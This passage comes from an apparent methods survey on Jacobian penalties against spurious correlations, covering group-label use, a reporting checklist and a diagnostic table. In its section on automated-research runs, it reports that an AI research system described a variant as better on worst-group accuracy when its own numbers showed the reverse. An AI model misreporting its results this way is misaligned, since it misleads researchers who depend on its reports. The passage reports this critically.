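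Recent papers therefore distinguish group labels used in training from those used in validation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) marks the two separately in its results. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) divides its baselines into methods that use group labels in training, methods that use them only in validation, and methods that use none. If λ was chosen using worst-group validation accuracy, the penalty belongs with the methods that use group labels in validation, even if training used none.

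### The automated-research runs

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, an AI system that generates research ideas, writes code and runs experiments. One of its example outputs appears to test a Jacobian penalty directly. The method, called Attribute-Jacobian Regularization, penalises the derivative of the loss with respect to a coefficient that changes a suspected spurious attribute, such as one that mixes a coloured image with its greyscale copy.

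Worst-group accuracy on coloured digits was 95.4% with the penalty and 94.4% without it. On coloured clothing images, it was 31.1% with the penalty and 31.5% without. In a later experiment, every method scored 100% in every group on both datasets, so those tests could not distinguish between the methods.

The later experiment also used CIFAR-10 photographs with warm or cool tints. The variant with the lowest sensitivity (0.0084, against 0.0107 for ordinary training) had the lowest worst-group accuracy (71.1%, against 80.9%). The records are too unclear to conclude that lower sensitivity again failed to reduce reliance, although the results look like another such case. The records include neither the code nor the spread over seeds. In its own analysis, the system described the variant as slightly better than the others on worst-group accuracy, although its numbers show the reverse. Yamada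 and colleagues describe the final stage as a test of how strongly the spurious feature varies during training, but according to the log, it tested different schedules for λ.

Yamada and colleagues present the runs as examples of the system's output at each stage, not as a study of the penalty, so the runs should not count as evidence for or against the penalty.

### What to report

A report on a Jacobian penalty should include:

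- the version of the dataset, and how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training, validation and test data
- every use of group labels, including for choosing λ and deciding when to stop training
- accuracy and number of test images for every group, not only the worst
- accuracy with the training correlation and with the correlation reversed
- flip rates for spurious, core and neutral edits
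- relative sensitivity, with the layer, directions, amplitudes and step size
- results for ordinary training and the four controls, tuned with equal effort
- the number of seeds and the spread between them

The table lists common patterns in these results, with their likely causes and remedies.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The norm falls but worst-group accuracy does not change | The features shrank, or all sensitivities fell together | Standardise the features and measure relative sensitivity |
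| Sensitivity to small steps falls but full edits still flip predictions | The encoder is flat only near the training images | Penalise the whole change between paired images |
| Worst-group accuracy rises but the flip rate does not fall | The decision threshold moved | Give the baseline the same class balance and threshold tuning |
| Flip rates fall for both spurious and core edits | The penalty suppresses core features | Lower λ or correct the directions |
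| Reversed accuracy exceeds what the core feature allows | The network predicts against the spurious feature | Lower λ and compare both correlations |
| Training on noisy or edited inputs does equally well | The penalty adds nothing to accuracy | Keep the augmentation and drop the penalty |
| Wrong directions do equally well | The gain comes from general smoothing | Use a uniform penalty, or estimate the directions again |
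| The best method changes from seed to seed | The worst group is too small, or the gain is too small | Run more seeds and collect more minority examples |
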